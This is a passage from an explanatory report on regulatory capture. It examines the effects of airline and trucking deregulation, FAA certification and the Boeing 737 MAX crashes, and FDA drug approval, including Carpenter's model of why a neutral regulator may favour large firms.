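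The fall in the price of certificates is stronger evidence, because a recession alone would probably not have made them nearly worthless. The trade association estimated that the operating rights they conferred were worth 15 to 20 percent of a carrier's annual revenue, or $5.1 billion to $6.8 billion for all carriers with revenue above $1 million. After the 1980 Act the rights lost nearly all their value, and accounting rules required carriers to write off the roughly $775 million that appeared on their books. Wilson Freight had paid $2.4 million for the right to carry goods from Cincinnati to Atlanta, and about six years later it sold that right for $6,000.

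Some of the lost value had not been monopoly profit. Truckers had also bought rights to avoid the ICC's roundabout routes, and the Act removed most of the need to do so.

### Accidents after deregulation

Opponents of deregulation had warned that competition would reduce profits and lead firms to spend less on maintenance and training. Nancy Rose, an economist then at MIT, tested this for large scheduled airlines in *Fear of Flying* (1991). She calculated the trend in accidents per million departures from 1955 to 1977 and extended it to 1990. Accident rates after 1978 stayed close to the trend, and Rose found no statistically significant effect of deregulation. Rates for 1987–90 were slightly above the trend, but four years were too few to tell a real change from chance.

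The Cato Institute's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* describes a study that used a different measure, deaths per billion passenger-miles from 1964 to 1986, and also found no harmful effect.

The causes of accidents did not change in the way opponents had feared either. Rose reports a study by Oster and Zorn, which found that the total accident rate of established airlines fell by 54 percent between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Accidents that began with equipment failure, which should have increased if airlines had been neglecting maintenance, fell by 71 percent.

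New airlines had a worse record on deaths. Rose gives the following figures, which Barnett and Higgins calculated for domestic jet flights.

| Airlines | Period | Passenger's risk of death per flight |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1971–78 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| All | 1979–86 | 1 in 7.4 million |
| Established | 1979–86 | 1 in 11.8 million |
| New | 1979–86 | 1 in 870,000 |

The last figure is based on only three fatal accidents, one each at three of the 19 new airlines. Most studies that counted all accidents found new airlines no worse than established ones. Flying also became safer overall while these airlines were entering the market.

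Small towns were a separate worry, because commuter airlines with small aircraft often replaced jets there. In 1979–85, commuter airlines had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, compared with 0.38 for the trunk airlines. The rate was 0.67 for the 20 largest commuter airlines, which were usually the ones that replaced the jets. Allowing for the commuter flights' fewer stops, Oster and Zorn estimated 0.87 deaths per million trips, compared with 0.60 on the jets. Driving the same routes would have caused 1.9 to 2.3 deaths per million trips, so travellers who switched from driving to a commuter flight became safer.

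The fear of cost-cutting did have some basis. Rose, in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents, particularly among smaller carriers. A rise in an airline's operating margin from 5 to 10 percent was associated with about 5 percent fewer accidents the following year and over 15 percent fewer fatal accidents. Competition could therefore have made flying more dangerous if nothing else had restrained the airlines.

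Safety regulation is a likely restraint. In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules on pilots, training and maintenance for commuter airlines, and those airlines' passenger death rate then fell by more than half. Because the rules changed in the same year as the economic law, nobody can credit deregulation with that improvement. The airline evidence suggests only that the government could stop limiting the number of airlines without making flying more dangerous, as long as it kept regulating safety.

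The evidence on trucks is less clear. Dammen (2005), in *The Effects of Safety Practices, Technology Adoption, and Firm Characteristics*, reviews the studies and cautiously concludes that deregulation had little or no effect on safety. Studies of overall accident rates pointed in different directions:

- Traynor and McCarthy (1991), in *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety*, found that deregulation had not made roads more dangerous and might have made them safer.
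- Alexander, in *Motor carrier deregulation and highway safety*, found lower rates of death and injury but no change in the rate of accidents as a whole.
- Daicoff found that safety went on improving after deregulation, but more slowly than before.

The strongest evidence of harm comes from Corsi and Fanara, who compared new trucking firms with established ones in 1980–84. New firms had accident rates 27 to 33 percent above the established firms' average, and the very newest had rates nearly 70 percent above it. Studies of the whole industry could have missed this because the new firms were small and because vehicles and safety rules were improving at the same time. Poor accident data add to the uncertainty. The finding is a reason to inspect new firms more closely, which a regulator can do without asking whether the market needs them.

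### Who lost, and what still keeps newcomers out

Michael Belzer, an economist and former truck driver, argued in *Sweatshops on Wheels* (2000) that freight had become cheap because drivers worked for lower wages in harsher conditions. Wage figures support at least part of this. Crandall (1986), in *Economic Rents as a Barrier to Deregulation*, reports that hourly earnings in trucking rose by 13.9 percent between 1980 and 1984, while those in the private sector as a whole rose by 25.1 percent. Truckers earned 38 percent more than the average private-sector worker in 1980 and 26 percent more in 1984. Before the Act, the ICC predicted that truckers' wages would fall by 21 percent in five years, so Congress knew that truckers were likely to lose from it.

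Crandall thinks unionised workers lost more from deregulation than owners did. He estimates the owners' loss at perhaps $400 million in trucking and almost nothing in airlines. Whether the workers' loss counts against deregulation depends on how much of their pay came from keeping rivals out. Some of it did, but the pay cut was still hard on drivers with mortgages.

In 1975 the airlines' trade association told Congress that deregulation would badly hurt small cities, eliminating 272 nonstop routes of the trunk airlines and 826 subsidised regional routes. The outcome was much milder. *Surprises of Airline Deregulation* (Kahn 1988) reports that weekly departures from the smallest towns hardly changed between 1978 and 1987, while those from somewhat larger towns rose by 42 percent. Kahn had chaired the CAB as it relaxed its control, so he was defending his own work. His averages can also hide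 towns that lost most of their flights, and they count a small propeller aircraft the same as a jet. The market alone did not produce this result, because Congress had guaranteed air service for ten years to every city named on an airline's certificate and paid subsidies where necessary.

In *Why Flying Is Miserable* (2023), law professor Ganesh Sitaraman argues more broadly that deregulation led to a few dominant airlines and poorer service for many places, and that the government should regulate the industry again. Much of the early competition did disappear. By the end of 2011, six of the 23 older airlines remained and carried 59 percent of domestic traffic. Mergers have since left American, Delta, United and Southwest as the "Big Four".

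National totals are a poor guide to the choices on a particular route, though. One standard index of concentration is 1 for a monopoly and 0.5 for two equal competitors. On the average route, it fell from 0.55 in 1980 to 0.41 in 1986, then rose to about 0.46 in 2008–11, before American merged with US Airways. ITIF's *Comments to the Departments of Justice and Transportation Regarding Competition* (2025) adds that Southwest long behaved differently from the other three. When it entered a route or threatened to, the older airlines cut their fares by an average of 30 percent.

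The threat of entry had only a modest effect on fares, although some supporters of deregulation had expected it to keep them low everywhere. Fares stayed noticeably higher on routes with a single airline. Even without entry licensing, an airline that dominates a hub airport can offer more flights and a more useful frequent-flyer scheme than a newcomer with two or three routes, and it may control most of the gates. Antitrust law can deal with some of these advantages, but the government allowed many of the mergers that strengthened them, particularly in the 1980s.

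The government also helped create one of the barriers. It limited the number of takeoffs and landings at four crowded airports, including LaGuardia in New York. In 1985 it made landing slots tradeable and gave most of them to the airlines already using them, holding back a few for newcomers. An airline that passed every safety and fitness check could still be unable to land at LaGuardia at a useful hour unless an incumbent sold it a slot.

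## How aircraft certification works and how Boeing influenced it

The FAA's safety rules, which survived airline deregulation, don't let manufacturers block a rival's aircraft by arguing that they would lose sales. But manufacturers know far more about their designs than the FAA does, and their employees do much of the checking on the FAA's behalf, so they can influence certification in other ways. The best-documented example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

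### From application to certificate

A manufacturer first applies for a type certificate, then agrees with the FAA on the certification basis, the list of rules that the design has to meet. For airliners, most of these rules come from a published set of standards on matters such as handling near a stall and warnings to pilots. The FAA can add special conditions for features that the standards do not cover, and it sometimes accepts a different solution that it considers equally safe.

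The two sides also agree on how the manufacturer will show that it has met each rule, for example through calculations, simulator sessions or flight tests. The manufacturer must work out what would happen if each system failed and grade the result as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable and must not result from any single fault. Milder grades require less protection, so a manufacturer that grades a failure too low may leave out a backup that the aircraft needs.

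FAA engineers, or people acting for the FAA, examine the evidence and formally find that the design complies with each rule. The FAA then issues a type certificate for the design. A major project can take about five years, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up this review after the 737 MAX crashes, with specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate.

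A manufacturer that changes an existing aircraft can apply for an amended type certificate, which is easier to get than a new one. It normally has to meet the latest rules only for the parts it changed or that the changes affect. Even for those parts, it can ask to use an older rule if the latest one would add little to safety or be impractical. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967, and some of the rules it applied to the MAX dated from that year.

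This makes some sense, because a part that has flown safely for decades has a record that no new part can match. But changes can affect one another, and Boeing listed 201 significant changes between the MAX and the previous version. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the process handled separate changes well but did not deal effectively with their combined effect or with how pilots would cope with them.

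### Why Boeing employees do the FAA's work

Federal law allows the FAA to delegate examinations, tests and findings to qualified private persons. At Boeing, the FAA has authorised a unit inside the company to do this work. The members of the unit are Boeing employees, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they make findings. (Some proposals for AI would use separate private verifiers instead.)

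The FAA delegates work partly because the engineers who best understand a new flight-control system usually work for the company that designed it. Cost is another reason. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Most aviation authorities delegate for similar reasons, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the authority supervises it properly.

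The FAA had difficulty supervising Boeing properly on the MAX. The FAA office responsible for Boeing had to make some findings itself while also overseeing the company's unit. It was short of specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience with important parts of the aircraft. The FAA also employed very few experts on how pilots interact with automated systems. A regulator that delegates work because it lacks expertise will also find it hard to tell when that work is poor.

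### The decisions that led to the crashes

The fullest account of the MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after obtaining about 600,000 pages of records and conducting two dozen official interviews.

In early 2011 Boeing expected to replace the 737 with an entirely new aircraft. Its European rival Airbus had just launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with more efficient engines. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

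The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to pitch up, which can lead to a stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. It used only one of the two fuselage sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

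Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. One session cannot show how quickly most pilots would react, but it was a good reason to test the assumption. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of its employees who represented the FAA knew of it. The committee found no evidence that anyone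 told the FAA. Boeing replied that the rules did not require it to share those documents.

Boeing nevertheless graded an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. This grade depended on pilots quickly recognising and correcting the problem, and it allowed Boeing to rely on a single sensor. Elwell later acknowledged that Boeing and the FAA should have classed MCAS as safety-critical.

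At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system that adjusted the stabilizer. According to the minutes, calling it a new function could lead to "a greater certification and training impact". One of the Boeing employees representing the FAA agreed with the plan.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed turns. By 2016 it also needed a way to meet the FAA's rules on stalls at lower speeds. On March 30 of that year, two senior managers approved a version that could move the stabilizer further at those speeds. A few hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the stronger version only after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

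After strengthening MCAS, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, had approved the change without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He also did not know about the ten-second simulator result. After a test flight in June 2016, other employees raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation, but colleagues dismissed them.

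In August 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training, which it expected to take about two hours. It issued the amended type certificate on March 8, 2017. Five months later Boeing discovered that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors was not working on more than 80 percent of MAX aircraft. The safety rules did not require this alert, but Boeing had made it part of the approved design. It postponed the repair until 2020 and did not tell the airlines or the FAA until after the first crash.

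On October 28, 2018, a replacement sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out that the crew should cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day MCAS activated more than 20 times on the same aircraft, which then crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

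The FAA's emergency directive to airlines did not name MCAS, although an earlier draft had. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

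### Influence, error and concealment

Much of the poor FAA oversight that the House report attributes to "regulatory capture" is better explained by mistakes or by Boeing withholding information. In the report's clearest examples of influence, FAA managers overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request. One of these cases concerned lightning protection on the Boeing 787. The committee's leaders had also raised a dispute about whether debris from a failed engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables.

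Boeing also persuaded the FAA to exempt the MAX from part of the latest rule on crew alerting. Since 1982, new airliners have generally had a central system that helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing acknowledged that the 737's older alerts did not meet the rule and proposed arguing that compliance would be impractical. It asked finance staff how to structure the company's "cost story" and noted that it needed the support of the employees who represented the FAA. The rules allowed Boeing to request an exception on these grounds, but its plan treated the FAA's representatives as potential supporters. Some experts think a modern system might have made the warnings on the two flights less confusing.

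| What happened | Best description | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FAA managers overruled specialists on lightning protection and rudder cables | Influence | Managers sided with Boeing against their own experts |
| The FAA exempted the MAX from part of the alerting rule | Influence, through a lawful procedure | Boeing planned its case around cost and training |
| Boeing approved a stronger MCAS that used one sensor | Error, under pressure of cost and schedule | The chief project engineer did not know how it worked |
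| FAA offices did not share what they knew about MCAS | Error | Poor communication within the agency |
| Boeing played down MCAS as a new function | Concealment | The minutes give avoiding scrutiny as a reason |
| Boeing delivered aircraft with an alert that did not work | Concealment | It had known since August 2017 |

In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, the following year. The deception counts against the idea that Boeing controlled the FAA, because a company that could rely on its regulator to approve whatever it wanted would have had less reason to deceive it.

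Two less partisan reviews focused more on weaknesses in the certification process. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established procedure, but the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS. The FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in old designs, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that nobody had presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. Boeing had spread the information across many documents and did not update some of them when the design changed.

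These reviews do not clear Boeing of influencing the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made findings for the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of those employees, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived such pressure. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by a Republican, reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. Those tests took place after the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

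Carpenter and Moss's test for capture gives a mixed result. The public interest is easier to identify in aircraft certification than in the airline route cases, because Congress told the FAA to make aircraft safe and the standards are public. The overruling of specialists is evidence that some decisions moved away from that interest, and Boeing's documents show that it deliberately sought easier treatment. But the lightning and rudder-cable disputes did not cause the crashes. The crashes resulted from errors that came largely from poor engineering and from information that the FAA never received or did not understand.

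The evidence therefore supports corrosive capture of particular decisions more strongly than capture of the whole agency. The industry may also have exerted influence through Congress. Boeing and other manufacturers lobbied for a law, passed in October 2018, that gave companies a larger role in certification. The law came too late to affect the MAX's certificate, but the lobbying shows that the industry was trying to change the system as well as individual decisions.

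### Attempts to make the FAA more independent

The FAA's relationship with the industry had worried Congress long before the MAX. The 1958 Act gave the agency a duty to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. Critics argued that an agency responsible for the industry's growth would hesitate to impose costs on it. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing 110 people, Congress removed the duty to promote aviation and made safety the highest priority, but it still expected the FAA to encourage aviation's development.

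The MAX case suggests that changing the FAA's stated purpose was not enough. In a draft survey from 2020, 43 percent of the FAA safety staff who responded thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49 percent thought it would not address safety concerns. Many believed that senior leaders cared too much about companies' business goals. These are opinions, and morale may have been at its lowest so soon after the crashes. But they are consistent with the cases in which managers overruled specialists more than twenty years after Congress changed the law.

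The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 dealt more directly with the problems the crashes had exposed. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating findings on critical new features. It also has a say in which of the manufacturer's employees can act on its behalf, and companies face civil penalties if supervisors interfere with those employees' work.

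The Act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after the end of 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX, the MAX-7 and MAX-10, so it lobbied Congress for an exemption. Congress passed a public law that lifted the deadline for both but required Boeing to add other safety improvements, including to MAX aircraft already in service.

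In February 2021 the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted. The office still doubted that the FAA's oversight could reliably identify future high-risk problems in Boeing's certification unit.

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The failure was in production, so a better design review would not have prevented it. A later inspector general audit found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of 737 and 787 production, as Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures* recounts.

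The FAA responded to the blowout by limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. Limits on output are more typical of entry licensing than of safety certification, but this one restrained Boeing, the incumbent, and if anything helped Airbus. The FAA had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

By then Boeing was also regaining the power to issue airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft. The FAA had withdrawn it for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, but it had not abolished Boeing's certification unit, and in May 2025 it renewed the unit's authority for three years. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks, as the FAA (2025) announced. Both reported similar findings about production quality over the next eight months, and on July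 20, 2026, the FAA (2026) let Boeing issue the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

The alternating weeks gave the FAA a useful comparison with its own inspections. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was watching and that the company's powers depended on the result, so they may have been more careful than usual. The trial tested only the final check of finished aircraft, so it provides little evidence about whether Boeing employees would report a dangerous assumption in a new design, which was the problem with MCAS.

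The MAX-7 is better evidence of how the FAA supervises design. The agency certified it in August 2026 after almost a decade of review (FAA, 2026). It had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and how pilots interact with the aircraft. It also required changes to the flight-control software, crew alerts and engine anti-ice system. The FAA supervised the MAX-7 much more closely than the first MAX, but it may not do the same for aircraft that attract less public attention.

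### Whether certification kept rivals out

Certification has not protected Boeing from Airbus, its main competitor. The FAA has certified one Airbus model after another, and in July 2011 American Airlines ordered 260 aircraft from the A320 family. The FAA has also certified airliners from Embraer of Brazil and Bombardier of Canada. It can rely on much of the work of trusted foreign authorities, so these manufacturers do not have to repeat the whole process.

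Boeing used trade law when it tried to keep a foreign aircraft out of the American market. In 2017 it complained that Bombardier was selling its C Series jets to Delta at unfairly low, subsidised prices. The FAA had already certified the aircraft. The Commerce Department proposed duties of nearly 300 percent, but the International Trade Commission rejected the case in January 2018 because it found no injury to the American industry.

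Certification can still favour established firms by making entry expensive. The $10 billion estimate for a new Boeing airliner covers all development costs, so it does not show how much certification adds. A new manufacturer would have to develop a safe aircraft even if no regulator checked it. But its first design would also have to meet all current standards, while Boeing could keep some older features by modifying a model from 1967. Any manufacturer can use the rule on changed designs, but only if it already has a certified aircraft.

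Makers of small aircraft have complained more about the cost of certification because they spread it over far fewer sales. They argued that detailed rules made new designs too expensive and discouraged safety improvements. In 2013 Congress ordered the FAA to simplify the rules. The new standards, which took effect in 2017, specify the required level of safety and give manufacturers more freedom in how to achieve it. Because the complaint came from the industry itself, it is poor evidence that established manufacturers had wanted the burden to exclude newcomers.

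The failures should be weighed against a very good safety record. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide rate at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, averaged over five years. Only one passenger had died in an accident on a U.S. airline in more than ten years. The review gives certification a major share of the credit, though some of its members worked for the FAA. Better engines, navigation and pilot training also helped, so certification's exact share is unknown. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, but a defect in the airliner's design did not cause that accident.

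This record makes it unlikely that passengers would be safer without certification, even though Boeing sometimes bent the process in its favour. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, that would make the capture weak. The MAX also shows that a good average safety record can hide a serious failure in one model. Boeing strengthened MCAS partly to satisfy the FAA's rules on stalls, and the certification process then failed to catch the danger this created.

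## How drug approval works and whom it has favoured

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls the sale of new medicines in the United States much as the FAA controls new aircraft designs. A company must show that its drug is safe and effective, and the FDA can't reject it on the grounds that existing drugs already meet demand. But approving a drug takes more judgment than checking a design against engineering rules. Nearly every effective drug harms some patients, so the FDA has to decide how much harm a benefit justifies, often from evidence on a few thousand people for a drug that millions may take.

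### From the laboratory to the market

A company that has found a promising molecule first tests it on animals. It then sends the results to the FDA with a plan for testing the drug on people, and the FDA has 30 days to object. Phase I trials look for toxic effects, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials test whether the drug works and is safe in patients with the disease.

If the results are good enough, the company submits a new drug application, a huge file of trial data and manufacturing records. FDA staff spend up to 60 days checking that nothing essential is missing, and the review takes another six to ten months. If the FDA doesn't approve the drug, it tells the company what the application lacks, and the company can return with more data, so a refusal is seldom final. After approval, the FDA can require further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

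Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, calls this system approval regulation. The regulator makes the company run experiments and uses the results to decide whether the company may sell the product. The combination matters more than either part, because a company could ignore the results of required tests if nobody could stop it from selling the drug, and a regulator with only a veto would have little evidence on which to base its decisions.

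The veto affects companies years before the FDA uses it. The FDA usually wants stronger evidence than a company would need to convince itself, so companies run more and larger trials than they would without the veto. They also drop drugs they expect to fail. Carpenter (2009) describes the process as a game in which the company experiments and then submits or withdraws the drug. If the company submits it, the regulator approves or rejects it. The number of rejections is therefore a poor measure of how strict the FDA is, because companies never submit the drugs they abandon.

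Companies also have a reason to keep the FDA's trust. Patents make the newest drugs the most profitable, so even a company with several successful products depends on the FDA's decisions about its next ones. A start-up with one drug has a shorter record, so it has less reputation to protect and less evidence that it can be trusted.

### The 1962 law and the fall in new drugs

From 1938 a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could sell the drug if the FDA did not object in time. In 1962 Congress required companies to obtain the FDA's approval first and to prove that the drug was effective. Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative sold in many other countries, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up the American application by asking for more data.

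Thalidomide was an odd reason to require proof of effectiveness, since its problem was safety. The Cato Institute (2024) points out that the FDA had not rejected the drug when the harm came to light and might well have approved it eventually. It also quotes two drug researchers who thought the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market.

Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure the harm done by the law. In a 1973 study, he counted an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with a single active ingredient not previously sold) a year in 1951–62, and 16 a year in 1963–70. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he fitted a statistical model to the earlier years and extended it. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a piece strongly critical of the FDA. By that estimate,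 the law caused nearly all of the decline.

Peltzman then compared the value of the missing drugs with the money patients saved by not buying useless ones. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago credits him with pioneering this approach. He concluded that patients had lost on balance, by about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases would have cost them.

The size of the fall is hard to dispute, but its cause is less certain. A model fitted to the 1950s, an exceptionally good decade for antibiotics and psychiatric drugs, will predict similarly good decades afterwards. Thalidomide would have made doctors and companies more cautious under any law. The number of new drugs also fell in Britain during the 1960s, though less steeply, before Britain required proof of effectiveness. The 1962 law probably caused a good part of the American decline, but Peltzman's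 method could not separate the law's effect from that of other causes.

His count also gives a trivial drug the same weight as a major one. The steepest fall was in other new products, mostly new combinations of existing drugs, which dropped from 298 a year to 94. Many of these may have been no loss. When the FDA applied the new standard to some 3,400 products it had let onto the market between 1938 and 1962, it found about 1,000 ineffective. Peltzman could reply that the relevant measure is how much patients spent on ineffective drugs, but the figure makes it harder to believe that the market was already removing them.

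*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) cites a 1990 study by the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas, which found that the 1962 law reduced innovation more at small companies than at large ones. Thomas also argued that the largest companies gained sales because they faced less competition. Larger companies also had an advantage in the speed of reviews. Among drugs that the FDA approved in 1990–92, Mary Olson found that companies with more employees, more research spending and more applications got faster decisions, even after she allowed for differences between the drugs. GAO reported in 1995 that companies submitting more applications had shorter reviews.

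Many small companies have partly adapted by selling or licensing their discoveries to a larger company that knows how to take a drug through the FDA. This keeps them in research, but the larger company ends up selling the drug.

Later evidence on generic drugs, copies of medicines whose patents have expired, also suggests that approval rules affect competition. *Peltzman Revisited* reports that many more manufacturers entered and prices dropped after Congress renewed the generic-drug fee programme in 2017 and the barriers to making generics fell. It estimates that easier copying discouraged some innovation, but that the gain to patients was larger.

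### Why a neutral regulator may favour large companies

Carpenter replied to Stigler that even a neutral regulator can end up favouring large firms, and he based this argument on a mathematical model. In its basic form, companies have no political influence and their drugs are equally good. The regulator cares only about its reputation for protecting the public and about patients who want treatment.

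The regulator in the model doesn't know how dangerous a drug is. It watches the harm accumulate in trials, which is partly due to the drug and partly to chance:

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here X(t) is the harm observed by time t, μ is the drug's true danger, z(t) is random noise and σ is the size of that noise. The regulator starts with a guess about μ and improves it as data arrive. If v is the variance of its initial guess, its remaining uncertainty at time t is:

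S(t) = 1 / (1/v + t/σ²)

Approving a drug brings a benefit, A, which depends on how many patients need it and how well organised they are. But approval is effectively irreversible in the model, because withdrawing a harmful drug does not repair the regulator's reputation. Waiting therefore has a value of its own, since next month's data might reveal a danger. The regulator approves only when its estimate of the danger falls below this limit:

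η(t) = δA − (S(t)²/2σ²) × F″

The term δA, where δ is the regulator's discount rate, is the limit the regulator would use if it had nothing more to learn. The rest is a margin of safety. F″ measures how strongly the value of continuing the review responds to new information. The margin grows with the square of the regulator's uncertainty, so a less certain regulator requires a lower estimated danger before it approves.

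Familiarity affects the margin through v. Part of a drug's danger depends on how carefully the company runs its trials and how clean its factories are. The regulator can judge this better for a company that has submitted twenty drugs than for a newcomer. Suppose the variance is 1 among drugs from the same company and another 1 among companies, so that v is 2 for a newcomer. If experience has reduced the uncertainty about an older company from 1 to 0.2, v is 1.2 for its next drug. After one period of testing, with σ² also equal to 1, S is 0.67 for the newcomer and 0.55 for the older company. The margin depends on S², so it is about a third smaller for the older company if F″ is the same for both. The older company can therefore expect quicker approval even if its drug and its political connections are no better.

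Even a company that the regulator knows to be slightly worse than average may get its drug approved before a company unknown to the regulator, if the review is fairly short. As a review goes on, the data on the drug itself matter more, and the familiar company loses this advantage.

In the model, the first company to treat a disease has another advantage. Carpenter assumes that patients who have a treatment that works for them stop pressing the regulator for another. If a disease has 100,000 patients and the first drug cures 60 percent of them, approving it satisfies 60,000 people. A second drug with the same cure rate can help only 24,000 of the remaining 40,000. Even if the second drug cured 80 percent, it would help only 32,000 of them, so the regulator would still be in less of a hurry to approve it than it was to approve the first.

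The history of AIDS drugs gives this assumption some support. Activists put heavy pressure on the FDA while it was reviewing a new drug, ddI, and the agency approved it quickly. When they objected to the price of AZT, which was already approved, they chained themselves to the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, and the manufacturer cut the price from $8,000 to $6,400. Patients blamed the FDA when treatments were not yet available and the companies when treatments were expensive. Large companies are often the first to enter a new field, so they benefit most when the FDA hurries, and they can also survive a delay that might bankrupt a start-up.

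The model assumes a fixed supply of applications, although companies respond to stricter review by submitting fewer drugs. It also assumes the regulator has a perfect memory, which no agency with normal staff turnover has. The model can't establish that the FDA is neutral, only that quicker approvals for large companies are not enough to determine whether it is.

Other evidence could distinguish familiarity from political influence. If familiarity is the explanation, a company's size should matter much less once researchers allow for the number of drugs it has already submitted. The advantage of being first should also depend on how well patients, rather than manufacturers, have organised. Carpenter allows that the two may work together, since in his model political influence increases the head start of the first company to treat a disease. A delay caused by unfamiliarity is still a problem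 for a small company, but reducing it would take measures such as clearer guidance for first-time applicants, since better ethics rules won't help if nobody has behaved unethically.

### Fees, deadlines and lenient approvals

The evidence that the FDA has been lenient with drug companies is stronger than the evidence that the companies sought strict rules to hold back rivals. Much of the evidence of leniency concerns the speed of approval.

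In 1992, when patients and companies were complaining about slow reviews, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies pay the FDA a fee for each application, and the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers and promises to decide most applications by a deadline. The fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's drug programme. The FDA negotiates the terms with the industry every five years before Congress renews the law, so companies regularly get a chance to press for faster reviews.

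*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs that it approved at other times. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. The first estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 27.8, because few drugs are ever withdrawn. FDA staff also disputed the study's data. The study suggests that deadlines led reviewers to approve some drugs before they had settled their doubts. This doesn't show that the industry had captured the FDA, because many patients wanted the deadlines as much as the companies did.

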